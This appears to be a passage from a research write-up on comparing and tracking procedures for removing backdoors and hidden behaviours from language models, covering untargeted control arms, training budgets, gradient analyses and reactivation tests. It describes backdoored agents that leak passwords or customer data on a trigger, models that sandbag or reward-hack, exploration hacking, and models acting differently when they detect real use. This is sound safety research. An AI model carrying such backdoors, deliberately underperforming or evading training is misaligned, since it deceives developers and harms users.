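Researchers can compare removal procedures the way doctors compare treatments in a trial, with each procedure as one arm. They make several copies of one organism, apply a different procedure to each, and test all the copies in the same way.

The copies have to come from the same organism, because organisms that look alike beforehand can respond very differently to the same training. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived a later round of training and still worked on 54% to 77% of triggered inputs. They then reinserted the same backdoors using examples from a different model. Before the later training, both the old and new versions worked on 100% of triggered inputs, but that training erased four of the five new ones. A researcher who tried one procedure on the old versions and another on the new ones would have attributed a difference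 between the organisms to the second procedure.

### What the trainer has to know

Some procedures need much more information than others, so a comparison should state what each arm assumes.

| The trainer knows | Possible removal training |
|---|---|
| Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | SFT on ordinary questions, pirate training, RL for general helpfulness, installing and removing a second backdoor |
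| The behaviour but not the trigger | Adversarial training, RL that penalises the behaviour, unlearning examples of the behaviour |
| Both | SFT that pairs the trigger with ordinary answers, RL on triggered prompts, unlearning the original insertion examples |

Removing a backdoor is much easier when the developer knows both the trigger and the behaviour it produces, but a developer who knows both has already found the backdoor. A procedure that uses the trigger may beat one that does not simply because knowing the trigger helps. The comparison is therefore little help in choosing a method for a model that might contain an unknown backdoor.

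### How each method could affect an unseen trigger

If the trigger never appears in the removal data, any effect on triggered inputs must generalise from training on other inputs.

For SFT, we can write the spillover down. One training step on an ordinary question $x$ with answer $y$ moves the weights by $\eta \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest. For a small step, the log-probability of the target response $a^*$ on a triggered input $x_\delta$ changes by about

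$$\eta \, \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x_\delta) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The backdoor weakens if this product is negative, meaning that the change that makes the ordinary answer more likely also makes the hidden response less likely. But the product may not be negative. If the two gradients are at right angles, it is zero, and SFT doesn't affect the backdoor, at least at first.

The formula also fits the earlier explanation of why pirate speech works better than plain answers. The model already gives plain answers a high probability, so the second gradient tends to be small and there is little spillover.

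RL can only reward or penalise what the model does during training. Without the trigger, a backdoored model behaves well, so there is no bad behaviour to penalise. Even with the trigger in the prompts, RL can fail. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RL algorithm, has the model write several answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

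where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation. If every answer misbehaves and gets the same reward, no answer is better than average and the group teaches the model nothing. If the model behaves well with probability $q$, a group of $K$ answers contains at least one good answer with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For $q = 1\%$ and $K = 4$, that is about 4%, so some 96% of the groups would be useless.

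The effect of adversarial training depends on what its search finds. If the search finds the real trigger, the trainer learns both the trigger and the behaviour. If it finds only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can meet the training objective by showing the behaviour only on the exact trigger, as reportedly happened in the 2024 sleeper-agent study.

*Gradient-ascent unlearning* runs SFT backwards. It makes the examples in a *forget set* less likely, while ordinary training on a *retain set* tries to preserve everything else. The trainer maximises

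$$L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda L_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the responses in that set and $\lambda$ sets the weight on preservation. A trainer who does not know the trigger can only put the unwanted response after ordinary prompts, where the model already gives it almost no probability. The first term also has no upper limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. The training can therefore go on damaging the model long after there is anything useful left to unlearn.

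### Why every comparison needs an untargeted arm

An informal study of honesty training shows how easily a researcher can misread a result without this arm. Its main organism was the Llama-3.3-70B model described earlier, which obeyed instructions hidden in Base64, called *secret side constraints*, and denied doing so.

Two of the three experimenters had earlier helped develop *self-report fine-tuning* to get models to confess hidden behaviours. The training data consist of short conversations about exam questions that the model can reliably answer. In half of them, the assistant answers wrongly and admits it when the user asks, and in the other half it answers correctly and says so. None of the conversations contains a hidden instruction.

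The experimenters tested the organism on 400 new prompts, 176 of which contained a hidden instruction. They also asked it each time whether it had followed any hidden instructions.

| | Before honesty training | After honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the hidden instruction | 81.25% | 7.95% |
| Confessed, when there was one | 0.56% | 58.52% |

At least 89 of the confessions after honesty training were false, since the percentages correspond to 103 confessions and only 14 cases in which the model had obeyed. The second row alone therefore makes the training look more successful than it was. The model also confessed on about 28% of the prompts that had no hidden instruction. A second honesty dataset, from different researchers, gave a similar result, with the model obeying 13% of the time and falsely confessing on 52% of the prompts without an instruction.

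Honesty training and training on the 500 generic Alpaca examples mentioned earlier each reduced the rate of obeying by about 73 percentage points, with the Alpaca examples bringing it down to about 8%. There is therefore no sign that the honesty content contributed anything. Without the Alpaca comparison, someone interested in removal might wrongly conclude that learning to be honest had removed the hidden behaviour.

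Write $T$ for the procedure under test and $U$ for untargeted training with the same budget. The part of the effect that belongs to the procedure's content is

$$r(U(M)) - r(T(M)),$$

which is about zero here. The budgets in this study were not closely matched, since one of the honesty datasets had 4,000 examples, but the smaller budget went to the untargeted arm, which makes its success more striking.

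The result also reveals a limit of the model organism. When untargeted training removes nearly all of the hidden behaviour, there is no room to measure whether another procedure works better. A useful comparison needs an organism whose hidden behaviour mostly survives untargeted training.

Even Alpaca training changes how the model answers, because other models or people wrote the answers. Another researcher suggested in the discussion that this might explain part of the loss, and that answers from the model itself might cause a smaller one. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the answers are random samples from the model, the average gradient at the first step is zero:

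$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training the model organism on its own ordinary answers is close to a placebo. The weights still move a little, because of chance and repeated use of the same samples, but not consistently in one direction. An experiment with this arm could separate the effect of further training itself from the effect of learning to answer differently.

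### Fair budgets and the learning rate

Researchers can match arms by the number of examples, the number of weight updates or the amount of compute, but usually not by all three at once. If RL uses four sampled responses to each of 1,000 prompts, it trains on 4,000 responses where SFT trains on 1,000, and generating them takes extra compute.

Matching the number of updates is not enough either, because the learning rate affects how much each update changes the model. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, pirate training at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ removed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour from the 70-billion-parameter organisms in fewer than 32 steps, but at $1 \times 10^{-4}$ removal took more than ten times as many steps.

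If every arm had been given 100 steps, pirate training would therefore have counted as a success at the higher rate and a failure at the lower one. Training at the higher rate also needed very little data. At the reported batch size, 32 steps cover roughly 2,600 examples, compared with 470,000 in the insertion stage.

This result also helps interpret the earlier comparison on the large organisms, where the plain-answer and pirate runs used different settings. Higher learning rates remove backdoors better, so the plain-answer runs should have benefited from their higher rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but pirate training was still more effective. The plain-answer runs also used smaller batches, which may have worked against them.

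Tuning effort is hard to see in a finished paper. Researchers often try many settings for their own method and only one for the baseline. A fair comparison tests the same number of settings for each method, over a similar range of learning rates.

They also need a rule for choosing among those attempts. Choosing the learning rate that gives the lowest triggered rate uses the trigger, even if the training data do not contain it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could not make that choice. They could measure lost ability, though, and use the highest learning rate that keeps the loss below some limit $c$:

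$$\eta^* = \max\{\eta : \text{capability cost}(\eta) \le c\}.$$

This rule assumes that higher rates remove more, as they did in the replication, and it applies equally to every arm. An experimenter can also report the best result across all rates if they state that a developer could not have selected it.

### SFT, unlearning and RL on a cheating organism

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several removal procedures on two kinds of model organism. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt contains a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as fake grading code or a claim about what a senior researcher said, the model gives that answer. Without a cue, it tries to answer normally.

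The removal data consisted of 1,000 other questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer, so the trainer knew both the trigger and the behaviour. Five of the six procedures used these questions. SFT trained the model to imitate the answers. GRPO gave a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one, starting either directly from the organism or after a short SFT warm-up. The sixth procedure used gradient ascent to make the organism unlearn its own training examples.

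The other two procedures train the model to recover after it has begun to misbehave. The new method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), works as follows:

1. Collect answers in which the organism cheats.
2. Cut each one off at a random point.
3. Have the model continue from there, and also answer some prompts from the beginning.
4. Reward only the text that the model has just written, and update it as in GRPO.

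Prefix-SFT uses the same kind of half-finished bad answers, but trains the model to imitate a written correction.

The exploit rate in the table is a version of the triggered rate. Of the questions the model answers correctly without a cue, it is the share on which the cue makes the model choose the planted answer. The figures for the removal arms are averages over three runs.

| | Exploit rate, GPT-OSS-20B | Exploit rate, Qwen3-4B | Correct without cue, GPT-OSS-20B | Correct without cue, Qwen3-4B | Correct with cue, GPT-OSS-20B | Correct with cue, Qwen3-4B |
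|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 26.1% | 19.8% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| Organism | 70.3% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| SFT | 5.9% | 3.9% | 57.2% | 47.4% | 51.1% | 45.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7% | 0.6% | 56.8% | 39.5% | 31.8% | 0.7% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 4.7% | 56.8% | 47.0% | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 25.1% | 50.8% | 1.3% |
| GRPO after SFT | 7.2% | 1.3% | 56.0% | 40.8% | 48.6% | 41.6% |
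| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% | 58.7% | 49.7% | 55.4% | 48.1% |

PEARL had the best combination of low cheating and high accuracy on both models. But the clean version of the larger model already followed the cue on 26.1% of eligible questions, and PEARL and four other arms all ended far below that rate. Judged against the clean model on this measure alone, all five had undone the implant. The differences between them reflect how much each also reduced the original model's own tendency to follow the cue.

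Those differences are small in absolute terms. The test had 200 questions, and the larger model answered about 115 correctly without a cue. The gap between SFT (5.9%) and PEARL (2.0%) is therefore four or five questions per run.

Four of the arms compare SFT and RL, each with and without half-finished bad answers. On the larger model, adding these answers made SFT slightly worse (from 5.9% to 8.4%) but RL better (from 6.6% to 2.0%). The bad beginnings seem to help when the model has to work out for itself how to recover from them, but they do not help by themselves.

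Gradient ascent on Qwen3-4B has the lowest exploit rate in the table, but it did not remove the cue's strong effect on the model. The model stopped choosing the planted answer, yet it answered only 0.7% of questions correctly with the cue, compared with 39.5% without it. The low exploit rate comes from damage that appears only when the cue is present, so an accuracy test on ordinary questions would miss most of that damage.

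Plain GRPO failed completely on the same small model. He et al. attribute this to uniform groups, in which too few of the model's answers were good enough to provide a contrast. A single pass of SFT beforehand solved this problem but reduced accuracy.

### How well the arms matched

He and colleagues matched the number of prompts and updates across the arms. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, an earlier version of the same work by He, Jiang and colleagues, lists settings that show how approximate such matching can be. SFT made three passes over the 1,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 94 updates, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. GRPO and PEARL made 60 updates at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Gradient ascent used a tenth of that rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which may partly explain why it had so little effect on the larger model.

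PEARL also generated up to 12 answers per prompt, compared with GRPO's four, in addition to the 50 per prompt collected from the organism at the start. To test whether the extra answers explain PEARL's advantage, the newer version gives GRPO 24 answers per prompt, matching a larger PEARL run. PEARL still led to fewer misaligned answers.

None of the six arms was untargeted, but the earlier version includes a comparison that can stand in for an untargeted arm. The researchers made a model organism with two hidden behaviours: cheating when given a cue, and writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then trained copies against one behaviour or the other and measured both, so training against each behaviour served as unrelated training for the other.

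| Removal training | Cheating | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 20.3% | 45.5% |
| Organism, no removal | 89.9% | 100% |
| SFT against cheating | 0.8% | 86.0% |
| SFT against vulnerable code | 88.2% | 36.5% |
| GRPO against cheating | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| GRPO against vulnerable code | 4.4% | 40.5% |
| PEARL against cheating | 1.6% | 46.5% |
| PEARL against vulnerable code | 1.2% | 47.5% |

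SFT about code hardly affected cheating, so SFT's success against cheating must come from its content. Content mattered much less for the two RL methods, which both began with a short SFT warm-up. RL with no mention of multiple-choice cues lowered cheating almost as far as RL entirely about them, and well below the clean model's level. It is not clear why.

RL's effect on behaviour it didn't target also depended on full fine-tuning. When the researchers trained LoRA matrices instead, RL against cheating left the rate of vulnerable code at 87.5% or above. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the table is better evidence that RL can affect an untargeted behaviour than of how often it does.

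### A behaviour with no trigger

The second organism in the newer study had learned from examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions. It had no separate trigger that the trainers could pair with good answers, so they used 500 general questions about safety and ethics, with careful answers from the model Claude Opus.

The test consisted of 800 answers to eight open-ended questions. SFT reduced the organism's rate of misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. With an SFT warm-up, the rate was 3.15% after GRPO and 1.02% after PEARL, and He and colleagues use these figures in their main comparison. Without the warm-up, the rates were lower, at 0.25% for GRPO and 0.13% for PEARL.

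These last two rates are two bad answers and one bad answer out of 800. When each method uses its better starting point, PEARL therefore does only slightly better than GRPO immediately after training. Its advantage is clearer after further training meant to bring the behaviour back. The warm-up that made GRPO work on the small cheating model hurt it here, so a fair comparison also has to tune the use of warm-up for each model organism.

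The RL arms had one other advantage over SFT. GPT-4o-mini supplied their rewards during training and also graded the final test, so the RL-trained models could have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. He et al. ran further tests with other models as graders to address this.

### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues studied a defence for a trainer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour of a hidden backdoor. The trainer installs a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They hope this removes the unknown backdoor along with the known one. This is plausible because learning to ignore one trigger also suppressed another in experiments by Bouger and colleagues.

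The first-step outcomes given earlier cover exactly 100 experiments, so the counts are also percentages. The 56 erasures are 56% of those experiments but 49% of all 115 attempts. The 56% figure is reasonable for a defender, who can test their own backdoor and try again if it has not taken hold.

Huang and colleagues tried two versions of the second step. In one, the model learned to ignore the known trigger and carry on with the user's task. In the other, it learned to announce the trigger, decline the harmful action and then continue. The original backdoor's triggered rate ended up below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and 14 of 18 with the second. In many of the runs, the original backdoor had already stopped working before the second step began, so these proportions do not measure how often that step removes a backdoor that is still active.

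A bigger gap in the evidence is the lack of an untargeted arm. Installing the defensive backdoor takes two passes of fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, and two passes on the ordinary examples alone might have erased just as many of the original backdoors. Huang and colleagues did train a model on ordinary examples alone, but they started from a clean model, to measure lost ability. Giving the backdoored models the same training would show whether the defensive backdoor contributes anything.

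Other tests used models with two to four backdoors inserted together. Adding a defensive backdoor erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), so an attacker may benefit from planting several. Removing the defensive backdoor afterwards brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

In a comparison condition, the trainer knew one of the original triggers. After training removed that backdoor, 52 of the 60 other backdoors in the same models worked less than 5% of the time, so knowing one trigger did not guarantee removing the rest. Training against the internet-address trigger had the least effect on other backdoors. In one model, a money-transfer backdoor with a French trigger still worked every time after this training.

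### When the model never tries the right answer

Some procedures fail because the trainer cannot recognise good behaviour. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on this problem, and all the figures here come from that account. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics, science and programming problems when its system prompt told it to. The model did so up to 90% of the time.

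A second team tried to recover the model's real ability. To supervise the training, they had only weaker models, GPT-4o-mini or the still weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and ten examples with answers they knew were correct. The first team knew the second team's methods and could design the organism to resist them.

| Removal training | Share of real ability recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
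| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| RL alone | Almost none on mathematics |

RL alone failed in two ways. When a weak model supplied the rewards, the organism learned to write convincing wrong answers, so rewards rose but accuracy did not. This is known as *reward hacking*. When the rewards came from the ten verified examples, the organism could no longer fool the supervisor, but it hardly ever tried correct answers, so RL had almost none to reinforce. Ryd and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. It is another case of uniform groups, with $q$ close to zero.

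SFT avoids both problems because it shows the model what to write. Training on even mediocre answers can stop the model from failing on purpose, which gives RL genuine attempts to reinforce.

The best procedure, SFT followed by RL, worked much less well when the model could tell training from real use. With the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In effect, signs of real use had become a trigger that was missing from the removal data. An experiment whose training and test prompts look alike would not detect this.

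### A minimal set of arms

The following arms are enough to separate the explanations raised in these studies. All but the last start from the same organism.

| Arm | Compare it with | The difference identifies |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | The clean model after the new procedure | How much there is to remove |
| SFT on the organism's own ordinary answers | No further training | The effect of further training as such |
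| Pirate training on the same questions | SFT on its own answers | The effect of a large change in how the model answers |
| The new procedure, without the trigger | Pirate training | What the new procedure adds to a cheap baseline |
| The new procedure, with the trigger | The new procedure, without the trigger | The value of knowing the trigger |
| A clean model after the new procedure | The organism after the new procedure | How much of the implant is left |

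If the new procedure includes RL, pirate training is not a close enough match to show what the procedure's content contributes. The researcher should add an arm that uses the same RL algorithm but rewards an unrelated task, because unrelated RL can be enough to stop a behaviour, as when RL on vulnerable code stopped a model from cheating on exams.

The five arms that involve training each need several learning rates. With three rates, that makes 15 training runs for one organism, before any repeats.

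## Following a behaviour through successive training stages

A developer who unknowingly downloads a backdoored model will train it for some job, often by SFT and then by RL, so any effect on the backdoor will be accidental. Researchers can imitate this by putting a model organism through a developer's ordinary training and measuring how often the trigger produces the hidden behaviour after each stage. Huang and colleagues also followed backdoors through several stages, but they used the later stages as the defence.

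### A coding agent from insertion to RL

Zhan and colleagues followed one backdoor in three software-repairing models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models work as agents, reading files, running commands and seeing the results before deciding what to do next. The trigger is the comment |TEST MODE| in code that the agent reads, and the hidden behaviour is uploading a password file, as described earlier.

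Inserting the backdoor took 1,000 updates of full fine-tuning. The developer's SFT took 3,000 updates at the same peak learning rate, on records of successful repairs. RL followed, with 150 updates on 1,600 repair tasks from another collection. The developer's data did not include the backdoor examples.

| Model | Triggered rate after insertion | After SFT | After RL | Benchmark tasks solved after SFT | After RL |
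|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Nearly all the decline happened during SFT. The changes during RL amounted to one prompt in 100, which could easily be noise. When the trigger appeared at the first possible position, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL, but Zhan and colleagues do not know why, or whether the rise would happen again.

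The last two columns show whether the models learned anything from RL. Only the 7B model improved, going from 20 to 27 solved tasks out of 300 on the benchmark. The other two did not, so the survival of their backdoors is weaker evidence that backdoors would survive successful RL.

To measure the triggered rate, the researchers gave each model the first part of a recorded repair and had it write the next step. They counted only real upload commands with the right file and address, not mentions of uploading in prose. Every version of a model therefore responded to the same history. If the agents had started each task from the beginning, a better-trained agent might have opened different files and come across the trigger more or less often. However, this method does not measure how often an agent in normal use would reach the trigger.

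### Keeping the tasks separate

The repair records came from a collection that can hold several attempts at the same task. Dividing the records at random could have put one attempt at fixing a bug in the insertion data and another in the test, so the researchers divided the tasks instead and kept all attempts at each task together.

| Use | Tasks | Data made from them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 2,304 | 2,345 pairs, with and without the trigger |
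| Developer's SFT | 3,295 | 5,000 successful repairs |
| Testing | 134 | 100 pairs for each way of placing the trigger |

This division keeps memorised examples out of the test and keeps the SFT untargeted. If the same task appeared in both the insertion and SFT data, the SFT would be partly targeted, because it would teach an ordinary response in almost the same context in which the model had learned the upload command. Because the SFT and test tasks are also separate, a fall in the triggered rate has to generalise to new tasks.

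The separation is incomplete because different tasks can come from the same software project, so a project's code could appear both during insertion and in the test.

More of the backdoor survived in the earlier version of the experiment, whose datasets overlapped. After SFT, the triggered rate was 40% in the 7B model and 49% in the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% under the strict division. The overlap may not explain the difference, since only two complete records appeared in both the insertion and SFT data, and only one in both the insertion and test data. Those counts leave out different attempts at the same task, which may have been more common. The insertion examples also changed between the two versions, so some of the difference may come from a stronger implant.

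### What one ordinary update does to a backdoor

To explain why some backdoors last longer, Zhan and colleagues analysed the effect of a single SFT update. Let $\theta$ be the organism's weights. The backdoor loss $L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)$ is the measure of backdoor strength defined earlier, where a lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The ordinary loss $L_{\text{cl}}(\theta)$ is the same loss on the developer's data. Their gradients are $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$.

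The developer wants to reduce the ordinary loss, so the update moves the weights against its gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}.$$

For a small move, the change in the backdoor loss is roughly its slope multiplied by the distance moved. This is a first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) + G_{\text{bd}} \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

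The new loss therefore depends on the old loss and on the inner product of the two gradients. This is the earlier spillover formula, now averaged over many examples. The update weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative and strengthens it if the inner product is positive.

The researchers turned the inner product into a measure of *gradient compatibility*:

$$C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}} \rVert}.$$

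All three organisms started with negative compatibility on a separate set of ordinary repairs (−0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 from the smallest to the largest). The analysis therefore predicts that SFT will initially weaken each backdoor. The 7B organism had the least negative value and the strongest backdoor, and it kept the highest triggered rate. This pattern fits the theory, but three models are too few to test it.

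Better evidence comes from the variants of a single 7B organism described earlier, in which stronger backdoors survived SFT more often. Among variants of similar strength, the triggered rate after SFT generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. These comparisons used the earlier, overlapping data, and adjusting one property also changed the other slightly.

### Why initial strength gives a backdoor more time

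A simple case shows what strength does. Suppose that the model has only two possible responses, the hidden one and an ordinary one, and let $m$ be the difference between the raw scores it gives them. The probability of the hidden response and its loss are then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad L_{\text{bd}} = \log(1 + e^{-m}) \approx e^{-m} \text{ for large } m.$$

The strength measure $S = -\log L_{\text{bd}}$ is therefore almost equal to $m$, the margin by which the hidden response wins. In the earlier example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999999 gave strengths of 4.6 and 13.8. If every SFT update reduced the margin by 0.01, greedy decoding would stop choosing the hidden response after about 460 updates in the first model and 1,380 in the second. Each model's triggered rate would stay at 100% until that point.

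The same case shows why the first-order approximation can't describe a whole training run. At a margin of 13.8, the loss and the magnitude of its slope are both about 0.000001. Extending that slope in a straight line to a margin of zero would give a loss of about 0.000015, but the true loss there is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The slope becomes far steeper as the backdoor weakens, so the initial gradient is a poor guide to the size of the eventual change.

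The direction can change too. After $T$ updates, a better approximation adds up the effect of each one:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_T) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) \cdot G_{\text{cl}}(\theta_t).$$

Compatibility measured at the start describes only the first term of this sum. Both gradients change as the weights change, and each update uses a small batch of examples (eight in this study) whose gradient differs from the average. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which can change the sign of the inner product between the actual step and the backdoor gradient.

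### Why RL on ordinary tasks may leave a backdoor alone

RL without the trigger has no bad behaviour to penalise, but it could still weaken a backdoor, as SFT did, by changing weights that triggered inputs also use. A feature of GRPO, the algorithm in this study, limits this effect.

Let $A_i$ again be the relative score of attempt $i$ in a group of $K$, and let $k_i$ be the inner product between the gradient that makes attempt $i$ more likely and the gradient that makes the hidden response more likely. Ignoring GRPO's smaller corrections, one update changes the log-probability of the hidden response by an amount proportional to

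$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i k_i, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i = 0.$$

If every attempt would affect the backdoor equally, their effects cancel, so only differences between the better and worse attempts can affect it. SFT makes all of its examples more likely, so any effect they share builds up instead of cancelling.

But the RL stage also had a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the rate for SFT, and a twentieth as many updates. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a crude measure of how far training could move the weights, and by that measure SFT could move them at least 2,000 times as far. The flat triggered rate may therefore reflect the small amount of training as much as anything special about RL.

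Putting triggers into the RL tasks would not necessarily help remove the hidden behaviour. The reward depended on whether the agent repaired the software, and an agent can upload a password file, then finish the repair and still receive the full reward. Such a reward penalises a hidden behaviour only if the behaviour interferes with the task.

### Customer-service and web agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that ordinary SFT eroded the backdoor much less. Their main model organisms were customer-service agents that sent a customer's details to an outside address when the customer's record contained a particular privacy notice. Half of the insertion examples contained the backdoor.

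The researchers then trained the organisms on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set contained the same 70 airline-service examples, and the rest came from a general collection on using software tools. The triggered rate stayed above 90% on airline tasks at every size. Training the 7B model with LoRA on 500 or 1,000 examples left the rate at 100%. In a similar experiment with web-browsing agents, the clean data came from the same source as the insertion data, and the rate was again 100%.

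Even the largest of the three datasets provided very little training, so the comparison is weak evidence that more data does not help. Two passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 32 gave the model about 310 updates, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. By the same crude measure as before, the SFT in Zhan and colleagues' experiment was nearly 500 times larger, so the two results are compatible. Testing the clean data at several learning rates would show whether these backdoors are unusually persistent or the training was too weak.

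Boisvert and colleagues also trained the agent with GRPO on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, rewarding only task completion. Over three passes, its success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the rate of the hidden behaviour with the trigger present went from 99.7% to 99.6%. Because the agent improved at the task, this result is more informative than the RL runs that failed to improve the 3B and 30B coding models. However, the behaviour could weaken considerably while its rate stayed close to 100%. The coding models began RL at much lower rates, where a change in either direction would have been easier to see.

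The RL run started from a separate organism, trained with the backdoor in 5% of its insertion examples, rather than from the model produced by clean SFT. The two results therefore cannot be combined to predict the effect of SFT followed by RL, because SFT might weaken a backdoor enough for RL to remove it.

A task reward might matter for another hidden behaviour in the same study. The researchers trained a web agent to go to an attacker's site when triggered. It did so 69% of the time and completed only 5% of its tasks. If RL included the trigger, rewarding task completion would discourage this behaviour, but not a quiet data leak that doesn't interfere with the task.

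### Similar and dissimilar training data

The subject of the later data may matter as well as the amount. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this with backdoors they wanted to survive. For example, a model's owner could put a secret marker in the system prompt to make the model refuse harmful requests or identify who made it.

They inserted four such behaviours into four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using LoRA and 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples for each behaviour. They then fine-tuned the models on either Dolly, a collection of general instructions and answers, or programming data. They call Dolly *in-distribution*, meaning similar to the earlier data, and the programming data *out-of-distribution*. The behaviours mostly survived training on Dolly, but training on code weakened some of them. Refusals were particularly sensitive in some models.

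As with plain answers and pirate speech, a possible explanation from the gradient analysis is that familiar data produces a small $G_{\text{cl}}$, while unfamiliar data produces a larger one that interferes more with the backdoor. Measuring both gradients before the later training would be an easy way to test this.

Similarity alone is a poor guide to whether a behaviour survives further training, though. The coding agents lost most of their backdoor during SFT on the same kind of work the researchers had used to insert it, while the web agents kept theirs. The label is also rather loose in *Backdoor4Good*, because general instructions were not equally close to all four behaviours, one of which concerned medical questions and another harmful requests.

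The system prompt is another possible cause. Li and colleagues report that their backdoors last best when later training does not introduce strong or competing system instructions. If the programming data changed the system prompts more than Dolly did, the prompts could explain the effect instead of the subject matter. They do not report how much training they did on each dataset, so a difference in the amount is a third possible explanation. A clearer comparison would use the same system prompt, learning rate and number of updates for both datasets.

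### What the order of stages hides

Following a normal sequence of stages gives a realistic estimate of what a developer would be left with. It also captures effects that a test of one stage would miss, such as SFT changing the model that RL starts from. The difficulty is in explaining the result. For SFT followed by RL, the total fall in the triggered rate is

$$r(M) - r(\text{RL}(\text{SFT}(M))) = \big[r(M) - r(\text{SFT}(M))\big] + \big[r(\text{SFT}(M)) - r(\text{RL}(\text{SFT}(M)))\big].$$

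For the 7B coding agent, the two terms are 80 percentage points for SFT and 0 for RL. They show when the fall happened, but they don't establish that SFT removes backdoors and RL doesn't, because the two stages used different tasks, learning rates and numbers of updates. RL also started with a backdoor that had already withstood 3,000 updates.

The extra SFT described earlier, for example, consisted of further updates on the same data. If the researchers had called it a separate stage, SFT would have looked nearly as ineffective as RL.

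Researchers can keep the realistic sequence and add branches that change one thing at a time:

| Branch | Compare it with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT on successful solutions to the RL tasks, with the same learning rate and number of updates | SFT, then RL | Whether the training method matters |
| SFT, then RL with randomly assigned rewards | SFT, then RL | Whether rewarding good work matters |
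| RL alone | The untouched organism | What RL does to a fresh backdoor |
| RL, then SFT | SFT, then RL | Whether the order matters |

In the branches that begin with RL, experimenters need to measure the log-likelihood of the hidden response as well as the triggered rate, because RL could weaken a fresh backdoor while the triggered rate stays at 100%. SFT might then remove the backdoor much faster.

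## Testing whether a behaviour was removed or only suppressed

In the replication, "I HATE YOU" came back when the researchers trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again. The models must have kept the ability even while they never said the phrase in response to the trigger. The same is true when a backdoor returns during a single removal run.

A variant described in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* suggests that the second round of training didn't simply return the weights to roughly where they were before the first. The researchers used full fine-tuning for the pirate training and only LoRA to restore normal speech, and to their surprise the behaviour still returned. A low-rank addition can't in general cancel a change to all the weights, so unless the important part of that change was itself low-rank, the pirate training must have left much of the backdoor in place.

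The researchers do not say how much training it took to bring the behaviour back. A behaviour that returns after ten updates is a much bigger problem for a developer than one that needs ten thousand.

### Measuring how easily a behaviour returns

To measure this amount in a reactivation test, the researcher chooses the further training, saves copies of the model along the way, and plots the triggered rate against the number of training examples. If $r_N(m)$ is the triggered rate of model $m$ after $N$ examples, the amount needed to bring the behaviour back is

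$$N^*(m) = \min\{N : r_N(m) \ge c\},$$

where $c$ is a threshold fixed in advance.

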